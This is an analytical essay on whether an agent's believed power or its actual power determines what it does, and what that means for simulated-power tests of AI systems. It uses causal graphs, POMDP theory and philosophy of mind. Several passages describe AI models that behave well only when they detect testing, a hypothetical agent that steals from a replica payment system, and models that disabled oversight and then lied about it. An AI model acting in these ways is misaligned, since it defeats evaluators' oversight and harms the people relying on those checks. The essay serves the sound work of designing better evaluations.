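# Believed power and actual power: when an agent's belief settles what it does

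## The claim and the terms needed to state it

An agent's believed power is the power it thinks it has, and its actual power is the power it really has. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes, whether a person or an AI system. Believed and actual power usually match, but they can differ, by accident or because someone arranges it. When they differ, we need to ask which one explains what the agent does. This matters to people who test AI systems, because they want to know how a system would use power they consider too risky to give it.

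Suppose a company gives an AI agent the login to its payment system and asks it to pay the month's invoices. The agent can see the balances, add payees and approve transfers. The system may be connected to a bank, so that approved transfers move money, or it may be a replica that engineers have filled with invented suppliers and connected to nothing. The screens look the same either way. If the agent adds an account of its own as a payee and transfers the whole balance to it, has the company learned what the agent would do with real money?

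In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a human version of the case. An employee is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system and steal from it. She puts her chance of getting away with it at about 50-50. Success would bring her about $10 million and a life on the run under another name. She weighs that against how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. All of these are her own estimates or preferences. Whether the payment system is real affects her decision only through what she believes about it. If her employer had swapped the system for a replica overnight without her noticing, it is hard to see what could make her choose differently that morning.

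### Four combinations of belief and fact

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, even when others would try to prevent them. An agent with access to the accounts has little power over the money if a manager must sign every transfer, but a good deal of power if it can pay out before anyone can react.

Crossing what the agent believes with what is true gives four cases.

| | The agent takes the accounts to be real | The agent takes the accounts to be fake |
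|---|---|---|
| **The accounts are real** | A treasurer approves a payment, knowing that the money will leave | A trainee approves a payment in what she takes for the practice system, and the money leaves |
| **The accounts are fake** | An AI agent approves a transfer on a replica that it takes for the live system | A class works through an exercise on a system that everyone knows to be a dummy |

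Testers create the replica case on purpose. A simulated-power test is a staged situation that leads an agent to believe it has power it does not have. The trainee's case, in which an agent has real power but thinks it is in a drill, tends to come about by mistake. The agent may then do real damage by being as careless as a drill allows. An agent may also have power it simply doesn't know about, like a clerk who has never discovered that their password opens the whole ledger.

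The claim is that the agent's action depends only on the column of the table. The row determines what happens to the money afterwards.

### Belief as a matter of degree

Saying that an agent "takes the accounts to be real" leaves out how confident it is. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. An agent might have a credence of 0.95 that the accounts are real, or 0.6. It also has credences about other things that affect its choice, such as whether anyone is watching and whether the bank could reverse a transfer. An agent's belief state is the full set of its credences about its situation.

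The term comes from the theory of planning under uncertainty. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a robot navigating an office building in which many corridors look alike. It might be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that acting as if the robot were in the likeliest location is not good enough in general, because a lost robot should sometimes stop to read the signs on the wall, and a robot that has settled on one location has no reason to. Similarly, an agent faced with doubtful accounts may simply act if its credence is 0.99, but if its credence is 0.6, it may first send a one-cent payment to see what happens.

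A policy is a rule that maps each belief state to an action or to probabilities of actions. When it gives probabilities, two agents "act the same way" if they give each action the same probability, even if on a given day one transfers the money and the other does not. The total variation distance between two such sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If one agent transfers the money with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1, and the only alternative is to leave the money alone, the distance is 0.2.

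Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief state from the previous belief state, the last action and the latest observation. A policy then chooses an action based only on the belief state. For an agent of this design, the claim about power is close to true by construction. But this is a scheme for building agents, and it is an open question how closely a person or a language model resembles it.

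*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) takes the view that worries about strategic behaviour in tests don't depend on consciousness or true understanding, only on the system behaving as if it were reasoning strategically. Belief can be understood in the same modest sense here, so a language model's operative belief is whatever guides its action in the way a belief would. Its stated belief is the belief expressed in its output, including its written reasoning, and the two may differ. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, which may show up in its words, its actions or both.

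### Screening off

Stating the claim also requires a way to say that belief settles the action and the facts add nothing. Hans Reichenbach supplied one, called screening off, in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The belief B screens off the facts W from the action A when, once B is known, learning W does not change the probability of A.

The standard illustration is a barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) credits to Jeffrey (1969). A drop in the mercury is often followed by a storm, so anyone who sees the mercury fall should expect bad weather. A fall in air pressure causes both, and the mercury has no effect on the storm. Once you know that the pressure has fallen, reading the barometer doesn't help you predict the storm any better. A storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken and the mercury hasn't moved.

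The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives numbers for Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose leading actors eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor falls seriously ill with probability 0.8 if the food is bad and 0.1 if it is not, independently of the other. If you know nothing about the food, the chance that the leading lady is ill is 0.17, and hearing that the leading man is ill raises it to about 0.43. If you already know that the food was bad, the chance is 0.8, and hearing that the leading man is ill does not change it.

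In both examples one cause has two effects. Power, belief and action form a chain instead: the state of the accounts influences what the agent believes, and what it believes influences what it does. Screening off applies to chains too. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, sets out the formula that Reichenbach gave for an event lying causally between two others. With W for whether the power is real, B for the agent's belief state and A for its action, it reads:

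P(A | B, W) = P(A | B)

The left side is the probability of the action given both the belief state and the fact, and the right side is its probability given the belief state alone. The equation is consistent with an overall correlation between real power and behaviour. Agents in front of real accounts will more often believe that the accounts are real, so knowing only that the accounts are real can help predict what an agent will do. Once the belief state is known, also knowing whether the accounts are real doesn't improve the prediction.

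Glymour also notes that Reichenbach's notation leaves it unclear whether the equality must hold for every value of the variables or only for particular ones. For the claim about power, it must hold for every belief state, because an equality that held only for agents with no suspicions would be of little use for testing an agent that has some.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that belief settles action may mean any of three things.

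The yes-or-no claim is that two agents with the same policy will act the same way if both believe that they hold power, or if both believe that they do not. This version ignores degrees of belief. Suppose that a policy is to move the money only if the agent's credence that the accounts are real is above 0.9. Two agents following it, with credences of 0.95 and 0.6, both count as believing that the accounts are real, but only the first moves the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when a variable with many values screens two things off from each other, one should not expect it to keep doing so after its values are lumped into two groups.

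The single-moment claim replaces the yes-or-no belief with the full belief state. Given the same belief state, the same policy gives the same action, or the same probabilities of actions, at that moment, whether or not the power is real. This is the weakest of the three claims, since each of the other two implies it, and the only one with a proof.

The course-of-conduct claim covers everything the agent goes on to do. It says that two agents with the same policy and the same starting belief state will behave identically from beginning to end, even if only one has real power. This is a much stronger claim, because belief states change as agents act and observe. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, in which the third is the goal and the others look identical. The robot starts with a credence of one third in each of the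 other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. Its credences become 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it tries again and still sees no goal, its credence in the fourth square rises to 0.736. An agent with a payment system also learns something each time it acts, and what it learns depends on what the system is actually connected to.

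The three versions can fail for different reasons, so each needs its own test, and the rest of the discussion takes them in turn.

### Why testers supply the belief without the power

The question matters because developers cannot safely give an AI system great power and watch what it does. Carlsmith explains why in the sixth essay of the same series. Some situations give an AI the option of escaping human control with a real chance of success. If developers offer it such an option to test whether it would decline, they run the very risk that the test was meant to rule out, and if the AI accepts, they may not get a second attempt. So they have to infer what an AI would do in dangerous situations from what it does in safe ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". One way around it, he suggests, would be to give the AI a "fake rogue option", which is a dangerous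 option that the AI thinks it has but does not. If this worked in every case, it would solve much of the problem by itself, though he does not think that anyone can count on it.

Ordinary safety testing relies on a related assumption, that a system misbehaves at the same rate in testing as in use. Kovařík and colleagues describe a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests before releasing it. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not want, and supposes that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, each independently of the rest. If all 1,000 tests come back clean, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can tell testing from use can write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards, so the clean results would be very weak evidence that the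 assistant is safe.

Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Kovařík and colleagues also cite, did something similar by purely mechanical means. Their software switched the engine to a cleaner mode when it detected an emissions test. The emissions depended on how the software classified the situation, so a car on the open road that happened to match its profile of a test would presumably have run clean there too.

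In game theory, an information set is a collection of situations that an actor cannot tell apart, and the actor has to follow the same rule in all of them. In the simplest model that Kovařík and colleagues offer, an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if satisfied, releases a second copy that cannot recall whether the test has already taken place. In these terms, the single-moment claim is that if test and release belong to the same information set, behaviour in the test is a fair sample of behaviour after release. Testers would prefer this arrangement.

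Much therefore depends on whether testers can produce the right belief in the model. *SysAdmin* (2026) describes a test environment that closely imitates the work of administering real Linux servers, partly to make it less likely that a model is reacting to being tested. The behaviour it looks for includes rewriting configuration files to disable security monitoring under the guise of "optimization". But the test depends on what the model believes about the server, and even a realistic server can fail to convince it.

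There is reason to expect that it sometimes will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI models can produce different outputs depending on whether they are being evaluated or deployed, and that leading models are starting to show this kind of situational awareness reliably. It also describes laboratory cases in which models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The claim is supposed to answer whether those models would also have disabled real oversight.

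An agent that believes it has power might act differently from one that actually has it, for three reasons. An agent that only partly believes in its power may act differently from one that is sure of it. Real power may come with signs that no tester can fake. Over many steps, the consequences of real actions may lead the agent somewhere that a simulation would not.

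## Why matching beliefs give matching actions at a single moment

An agent can respond to its situation only through the information that reaches it. If it acts on the beliefs it forms from what it sees, and nothing else connects the situation to its choice, then matching beliefs give matching actions at any single moment. Two arguments show this, one from the study of causal graphs and one from the study of planning with incomplete information.

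### From situation to action

The causal chain has four parts:

situation → evidence → belief state → action

"The situation" means whether the power is real. "The evidence" means everything the agent has observed, including the results of its own earlier actions. The evidence shapes the belief state, which leads to the action.

In *Causal inference in statistics*, Judea Pearl writes diagrams of this kind as sets of equations, one for each variable. Each equation expresses the variable as a function of its direct causes and a term for all the background factors that the diagram leaves out. The equation for the action would be A = f(B, U), where f is the agent's policy, B is its belief state, and U is any randomness in the choice, such as the random draw by which a language model picks its next word. The equation does not include W, which represents whether the power is real.

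Pearl stresses that the assumptions in such a diagram lie in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out any direct influence, while an arrow allows for one that may be weak or zero. The chain above has no arrow to the action from the situation or the evidence, so the argument depends on both affecting the action only through the belief state. It also depends on the background factors behind each variable being unrelated to those behind the others.

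### What the graph implies

Pearl's method for reading independence off a diagram is called d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". A path is an unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the value of a variable blocks any path on which an arrow leaves that variable. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head also blocks the path, unless you know its value or the value of something it affects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent given what you know.

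In the chain, the only path from the situation to the action runs through the belief state. An arrow points from the belief state to the action, so knowing the belief state blocks the path. The situation and the action are therefore independent given the belief state, which is the screening-off equation, P(A | B, W) = P(A | B).

The same result comes out of the algebra. In a diagram without loops or related background factors, the probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. With E for the evidence:

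P(W, E, B, A) = P(W) × P(E | W) × P(B | E) × P(A | B)

The probability of the action given both the situation and the belief state is this product, summed over all the evidence the agent might have seen and divided by the probability of that situation and belief state occurring together. The product of the first three factors sums to that same probability, so the two cancel and leave P(A | B). This requires only that the situation and belief state can occur together. If no replica could bring an agent to a certain belief state, there is nothing in the simulated case to compare.

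Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, proved that d-separation never yields a false independence if the graph is correct. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, showed that no other criterion finds more valid independences. Neither result depends on the form of the equations, so both hold whether the agent is calculating or reckless, and even if its policy includes tossing a coin.

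A belief planted by a tester should lead to the same action as one the agent reached by itself. Pearl represents an intervention by deleting the equation for one variable and setting that variable to a chosen value, leaving the other equations unchanged. For a chain of three variables, he shows that the last has the same average whether someone sets the middle one to a given value or it takes that value naturally. If the middle variable is the belief and the last is the action, an agent brought to a credence of 0.95 by a tester should act as it would if it had reached 0.95 unaided. The proof requires that the background factors behind the action be unrelated to those behind the belief. This condition can fail if the people who are easiest to fool are also unusually quick to act.

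### Why the belief state is a good enough summary

The graph rests on the assumption that evidence affects action only through the belief state, but an agent's history contains much more than its current credences. For example, the agent may remember every screen it has seen. Could two agents with the same beliefs but different histories have good reason to act differently?

The lost robot of Kaelbling and colleagues faces a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state of the world is hidden, each action may change it, and the agent gets only imperfect information about it. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives a test for when a summary of the history can replace the full history. The summary must give the same probabilities as the full history for the hidden state and for what the agent will observe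 next, whatever action it takes. Hauskrecht credits Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, with the result that the belief state is enough in the standard model. According to *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), Åström's controller already had the two-part design that Kaelbling and colleagues later used.

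To see why this works, consider what an agent needs to know in order to choose well. It needs the payoff it can expect straight away from each action. With b(s) for its credence in state s, that is:

expected payoff of action a = Σ b(s) × payoff(s, a)

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that the accounts are real. It values a successful transfer at 10 and a transfer on a replica, where testers would catch it, at −5. The expected payoff of transferring the money is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7. The payoff is 7 whether the agent reached that credence by reading a bank statement or by listening to a colleague.

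The agent also needs to know what it might learn and how that would change its beliefs. If it takes action a and observes o, its new credence in state s′ is proportional to:

P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum gives the probability that the action leads to s′, and the first factor is the probability of observing o there. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that the accounts are real and sends a one-cent payment as a test. A real bank would confirm the payment at once with probability 0.9, and a replica would do so with probability 0.5. If the confirmation arrives at once, the agent's credence rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20), or about 0.73. A second agent that started at 0.6 for different reasons would also reach 0.73 after the same confirmation.

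These calculations use the history only through b. The same holds for payoffs further ahead, because the agent can calculate them by repeating the same steps from each belief state it might reach. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore call the belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it properly, no further data about the past would tell it more about the present state or raise the reward it can expect. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a practical benefit of using the belief state, which stays the same size while the history gets longer with every step.

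*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) restates the result as a theorem that there is always an optimal policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the belief state. An agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring the rest of its history, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular agent does ignore it. When two actions are equally good, an agent might choose between them based on something it saw last week. A clerk who once fell for a replica might hesitate over a transfer that a colleague with identical credences would approve. To represent her hesitation, the diagram would need an arrow from the evidence straight to the action.

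The two arguments therefore support each other. The argument from the graph applies to both good and bad decision-makers, but it assumes that the arrow is missing. Planning theory gives a reason why the arrow is missing, but only for agents that choose well.

Hauskrecht notes in a footnote that belief states are not sufficient in models where observations or actions take effect only after a delay. Suppose a bank carries out each transfer an hour after approval. Two clerks may have the same credences about the current balances, but if one has already approved a payment that is still in the queue, she has a reason not to approve it again. The obvious fix is to count the queue as part of the situation, so that a full belief state includes beliefs about it.

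### What has to match

The single-moment claim holds when the agents' belief states match in full, the agents have the same aims and policy, and real power affects the action only through belief.

For two agents' beliefs to match fully, the agents must share the same credence that the power is real, since a yes-or-no belief is too coarse, and they must also agree about how much work lies ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that when an agent has a fixed number of steps ahead of it, the best policy usually depends on how many are left, and the choice on the last step can be very different from earlier ones. An AI agent on a replica might expect its work to end with the current invoice, while one on the live system expects to pay invoices for months. Both may be equally sure that the accounts are real, but only the second expects future access that it could lose by stealing now.

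Aims and policy raise a less obvious problem. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on Pearl's rules, explains that two unrelated causes become related once you know that their common effect has occurred. If either cause would account for the effect, ruling one out makes the other more likely. An agent can believe that the accounts are real because they are, or because it is trusting. An agent that believes a flimsy replica is real is therefore probably trusting.

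Suppose half of a group of people are trusting and half are wary. The live system convinces everyone, but the replica convinces only the trusting half. Once convinced, trusting people transfer the money 70% of the time and wary people 20% of the time. Convinced people therefore make the transfer 45% of the time on the live system and 70% on the replica. This 25-point gap appears even though the two groups hold the same belief and real power has no effect of its own on anyone. Comparing trusting people only with other trusting people removes the gap.

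Statisticians call this confounding between the mediator (here, belief) and the outcome (action). *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the absence of such confounding among the assumptions that Pearl's method needs to separate an effect that runs through a mediator from one that doesn't. Randomly assigning people to the live system or the replica would not remove the confounding, because the assignment doesn't determine who ends up convinced. The problem is smaller for copies of a single AI model, which share a policy, as long as the company doesn't retrain the model between testing and release.

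### Routes around belief

The remaining condition fails if real power changes the action while the belief state stays the same. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, offers a definition of such an influence. A controlled direct effect is the change in an outcome when the cause changes and everything in between is held at chosen values. One of his examples is a court ruling on discrimination, in which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. For power, the question is whether the agent would have acted the same way if the accounts had been fake and its belief state had been the same. If the answer is no for even one belief state, real power affects the action other than through belief.

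Computing time could provide one. The live system might come with a large cluster of machines on which the agent can work out its plans, and the replica with a single machine. Finding the best action for a belief state can take an enormous amount of calculation. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The standard method describes the value of each belief state by a collection of linear functions. According to Hauskrecht, in the worst case their number grows roughly as the number of actions raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions and two possible observations, his formula gives 81 functions for a plan of three steps, 6,561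 for four and about 43 million for five.

An agent with one machine might look three steps ahead and pay the invoices, while an agent with a cluster looks five steps ahead and finds a way to steal the money, even if both have the same beliefs about the accounts. Telling the first agent that it has a cluster wouldn't let it look further ahead, because it can't compute on machines it doesn't have.

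Working memory can make the same kind of difference, since an agent with room to write out a long plan can follow a line of reasoning that another would have to cut short. A difference in stored records, by contrast, can keep the two belief states from matching. If the live system keeps a log of past payments and the replica doesn't, the agent that reads the log will have different beliefs from the agent in the replica.

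Real power might also alter the agent directly. A head of government woken every night by real emergencies makes decisions while tired, but a player in a one-afternoon exercise is fresh, even if fully convinced that the exercise is real. They could have the same beliefs about their power and still decide differently, because fatigue affects judgement. Similarly, an AI model could act differently in testing if a company tested the full version but ran its live product on a compressed one to save money. Testers can remove some of these differences by giving the replica the same machines, memory and model version.

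A route can show up under one belief and not under another. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is receiving a certain treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. If doctors hold his aspirin intake at zero, the treatment appears to do nothing by itself, but at some other level it works. The effect of extra computing time might likewise depend on what the agent believes. An agent that thinks the accounts are fake has little reason to plan a theft, however many machines it has. If testers compared the live system with the replica using only agents that thought they were in a drill, they might find no difference and miss a large one among agents that thought the accounts were real.

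Another of Pearl's examples is almost a simulated-power test. A firm wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing that the firm has taken some decision, while secretly telling its own people to ignore it. The bluff produces the decision's indirect effect, which is the part that comes from the competitor's reaction. In a simulated-power test, the agent is in the competitor's position, and the tester withholds the power but gives the agent the belief that the power would have produced. If power affects the agent's choice only through belief, this indirect effect is the whole effect of power on that choice.

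### When beliefs match only roughly

In practice, a replica will convince some agents and not others, so the beliefs it produces will only resemble those that real power would produce. There is a limit to how much this can change the agent's behaviour. Let p(b) be the probability that real power leads to belief state b, and q(b) the probability that simulated power does. Let f(b) be the probability that the agent performs some act, such as moving the money, when it is in belief state b. If the conditions above hold, f is the same in both cases, and the difference between the two rates of acting is:

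P(act | real) − P(act | simulated) = Σ f(b) × [p(b) − q(b)]

Now divide the belief states into those that are more likely under real power and all the rest. The first group contributes positive terms to the sum. Since f(b) is a probability and can't exceed 1, these terms add up to at most the group's total probability under real power minus its total probability under simulated power. The other belief states contribute zero or negative terms, so they cannot raise the sum. The largest possible value is therefore the difference in probability for the first group, which is also the largest difference that p and q have for any event. That is the total variation distance between them. Swapping real and simulated power gives the same limit in the other direction, so:

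|P(act | real) − P(act | simulated)| ≤ total variation distance between p and q

The limit applies to any act, and also to any set of acts, such as "moves the money or adds a payee".

For a worked example, suppose that each agent ends up in one of only two belief states. It is either nearly certain that its power is real or nearly certain that it is not. Real power produces the belief in 90% of cases and simulated power in 60%. Agents with the belief act half the time, and agents without it act one time in ten. Out of 1,000 cases of each kind:

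| | Real power | Simulated power |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the belief | 900, of which 450 act | 600, of which 300 act |
| Agents without the belief | 100, of which 10 act | 400, of which 40 act |
| All agents | 460 act | 340 act |

The rates of acting are 46% and 34%. This gap of 12 percentage points is well within the limit of 30 points set by the total variation distance between the beliefs. The gap disappears when belief is held fixed, because in both columns agents with the belief act half the time and agents without it act one time in ten. The whole gap exists because the replica convinced fewer agents.

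The gap is smaller than the limit because the belief only moderately changes how often these agents act. It would reach the full 30 points if they always acted with the belief and never without it. More generally, if the highest value of f is M and the lowest is m, the gap is at most (M − m) times the total variation distance, which here is 0.4 × 0.3, or exactly 12 points. This follows because p and q each add up to 1, so subtracting m from every value of f leaves the difference between the two rates unchanged.

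The gap grows if real power also affects action other than through belief. Suppose extra computing time on the live system raises the rate of acting from 50% to 60% among agents that have the belief. The overall rate with real power becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%, and the gap grows to 21 points. Twelve of those points still come from the difference in beliefs, and the other nine from the computing time. In general, the gap can be as large as the total variation distance plus the biggest difference that real power makes to f in any one belief state. That difference is Pearl's controlled direct effect, with the belief state held fixed.

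The 21-point gap is below the limit of 30, so a gap within the limit does not rule out a route around belief. Comparing only the agents that have the belief reveals the route, since 60% of them act with real power and 50% with simulated power. All of this applies to a single choice, and over many steps even agents that began with the same beliefs may diverge.

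## What counts as the same belief and the same action

A test of the screening-off equation compares agents that have the same belief state to see whether they take the same action, but it isn't always clear what counts as the same belief or the same action. Suppose that one AI agent works on live accounts while its double works on a replica, and that both think, "I can empty this account." Only the first agent is thinking about a bank account, and when both send the same transfer command, only the first takes any money. If these differences count, the agents differ in both belief and action, and the equation doesn't apply to them. But if "belief" just means whatever leads an agent to act as it does, the equation is true by definition and a tester learns nothing from it.

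### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. People there call the liquid in their rivers and lakes "water", and it tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. He then moves the story back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. A typical Earthman, Oscar1, has a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar2, who matches him in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. When Oscar1 says "water" he refers to H2O, and when Oscar2 says it he refers to XYZ, though nothing in either man's mind reflects the difference. Putnam concludes that "meanings" are not in the head.

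Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, and Tyler Burge extended it to thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that, on Burge's view, two thinkers can be physically identical even though one has thoughts containing the concept "water" and the other has none. It adds that few philosophers in the early 21st century denied this.

The two AI agents are in a similar position to the two Oscars. When the agent on the live system thinks "I can empty this account", "this account" refers to a bank account. When its double thinks the same words, they refer to a row of invented figures in a database. The rest of the thought differs less, because both agents learned the word "money" from text by people who use real money, and so both mean real money by it. The double is therefore wrong when it thinks that the system moves money, whereas Oscar2 is right that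 what he calls water is wet.

An agent that had never had any contact with the world outside a simulation, even through other people's words, might use "money" to mean the simulation's own tokens. It would then be right to think that it could move them. Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) draws a similar conclusion about a brain that has always been in a vat. A tester would have to give the simulated agent the idea of money before deceiving it about its power over money, but language models that learn from human writing already have that idea.

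### What the deceived double shares with the agent it copies

Jerry Fodor argued in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980; in Haugeland's *Mind Design*) that psychologists can leave reference out of their explanations of behaviour. He takes mental processes to be computations, which operate on representations according to their form (roughly, their shape), whether or not the representations are true and whatever they refer to. The surroundings affect a computation only through what the senses put into memory, so the same entries have the same effect whether they come from accurate senses or from a demon supplying falsehoods.

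Fodor illustrates this with a program by Terry Winograd that comes close to a simulated-power test. The program stacked simulated blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans in more or less ordinary English. Winograd had arranged its memory to hold whatever data it would have held if there had been real blocks to see and move, so Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot".

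He also has an argument, which he offers as a sketch, about what it takes to follow a rule. Adapted to the payment system, it compares two instructions:

- If the accounts are real, transfer the money.
- If you believe that the accounts are real, transfer the money.

An instruction can depend on whether an agent believes the accounts are real or on whether they are real. An agent that mistakes a replica for the live system obeys the first kind by transferring the money and the second by leaving the money alone. But it would try to follow either instruction in the same way, by finding out as best it could whether the accounts were real and then acting on its conclusion. An agent can't decide to take a further mental step only when its belief is true.

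In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor held that the two Oscars share "narrow" content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines this as content that doesn't depend on an individual's environment, while "broad" content does. In *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, Magnus and Cohen (2003) describe one way to divide a belief into narrow and broad parts. On their account, to believe something is to stand in the right computational relation to a mental representation that means the thing believed. The relation is the narrow part, and the meaning is the broad part. An agent on live accounts and its double on a replica can share the narrow part completely.

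Only one agent's thought leads to a loss of money, because the two agents' commands went to different places. One might object that this difference in effects makes the thoughts different. *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism* discusses Fodor's answer, which is that we should compare causal powers across contexts rather than within them. If Oscar2 asked for water on Earth, he too would get H2O. Likewise, the double's command would have moved money if the double had sent it on the live system.

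Lynne Rudder Baker replies that Fodor's argument either fails to exclude broad content from scientific classification or excludes all relational properties, even though some sciences classify things by their relations. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* reports that Fodor later gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994).

Burge based his objection on the practice of psychology. According to *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, he and others argued that even David Marr's computational theory of vision classifies perceptual states partly by the perceiver's environment. Suppose small shadows usually cause a certain pattern in the eye in one world, and fine cracks usually cause the same pattern in another. On Burge's view, the same physical state could represent a shadow in the first world and a crack in the second.

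This is a serious objection to Fodor's account of what mental states are, but a much weaker one to the claim about power. Burge can say that two physically identical perceivers see different things and still accept that they will move in the same way if given the same signals. For prediction, the relevant point is that an individual's history and environment matter to mental causation only as far as they influence the individual's internal, physical states. *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* attributes this point to Stephen Stich.

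The claim about power therefore has to use belief states in the narrow sense. An agent on a replica and an agent on the live system think about different accounts, so if belief states included what each thought refers to, the two agents could not share one, and the equation would have no pair of agents to compare. Using the narrow sense doesn't require settling what beliefs really are. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) says that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours depends on why he is interpreting it. Similarly, a tester who wants to predict conduct can count the two agents' beliefs as the same, while an auditor who wants to know which agent is mistaken can count them as different.

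Matching narrow beliefs is still demanding, because the agents must also describe their power to themselves in the same way. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. As Fodor notes, what he does depends on which description he has in mind. A clerk might know that she has the password to server 12 without realising that server 12 runs the payroll. A colleague who thinks of the same password as a way to stop everyone's pay might use it differently. So giving an agent a password in a test does not necessarily make it believe that it holds power.

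### One action under several descriptions

The same problem arises for actions. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house. She argues that these are four descriptions of one action. A person can know what he is doing under one description and not under another. If the man doesn't know the water is poisoned, he knows that he is filling the tank but not that he is poisoning anyone.

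Donald Davidson gives an example in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A man comes home and flips a switch, turning on the light and illuminating the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. He does alert the prowler, but his reasons explain what he did only under the description "turning on the light". In *Agency* (1971), Davidson argues more generally that all we ever do is move our bodies, and the rest is up to nature. An AI agent does even less, since it only sends out text, and what happens next depends on the machines that receive it.

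Suppose that the live agent and its deceived double each send a command to transfer the whole balance to an account of their own. We can describe what they do in several ways:

| Description | True of the agent on the live system? | True of its double on the replica? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the transfer command | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to take the company's money | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the company's money | Yes | No |
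| Leaves the company unable to pay its staff | Yes | No |

The claim that belief settles action can't be about taking the money, because whether the money moves also depends on the bank. Fodor makes the same point with *Pride and Prejudice*. When Elizabeth is rude to Darcy, she insults the man she will marry. A theory of how her mind causes her behaviour might explain why she was rude, but nobody should expect it to explain why she insulted her future husband.

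A tester checking whether two rates of acting are equal should count commands, because the tester can record a command without first deciding what the agent believed. But a record of commands doesn't show whether the agent was trying to steal. A trainee who empties an account in what she believes is a practice system may send the same command as a thief. As she understands it, her action is a harmless exercise. To call the command an attempted theft, a tester needs to know that the agent believed the money was real. If the tester defined the action as "tries to take real money", part of the link between belief and action would come from the definition.

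Estimating the harm also requires a figure from the bank's engineers for how often the live bank's own controls would stop the transfer, because the test doesn't measure that. Suppose that 30% of agents on a convincing replica send the command, and that the controls would stop one such transfer in three. If the agents' beliefs match those of agents on the live system, the chance that an agent there would empty the account is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%.

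### Williamson's burglar

An agent on a replica can believe that the accounts are real, but it can't know that they are, because nobody can know something false. For this reason, Fodor thought that there could be a psychology of belief but not of knowledge. Timothy Williamson disagrees, arguing in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge sometimes explains conduct better than belief does. If he is right, real power might make a difference to what an agent does, since only an agent that has power can know that it does.

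Williamson's best-known example, which Logins (2021) quotes at length in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house at the risk of getting caught. Williamson suggests that the burglar did this because he knew when he entered that there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he truly believed this would explain the search less well. He might have believed it because someone told him that the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would then have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably gone home. So knowledge at the start of the night makes an all-night search more likely than a merely true belief does.

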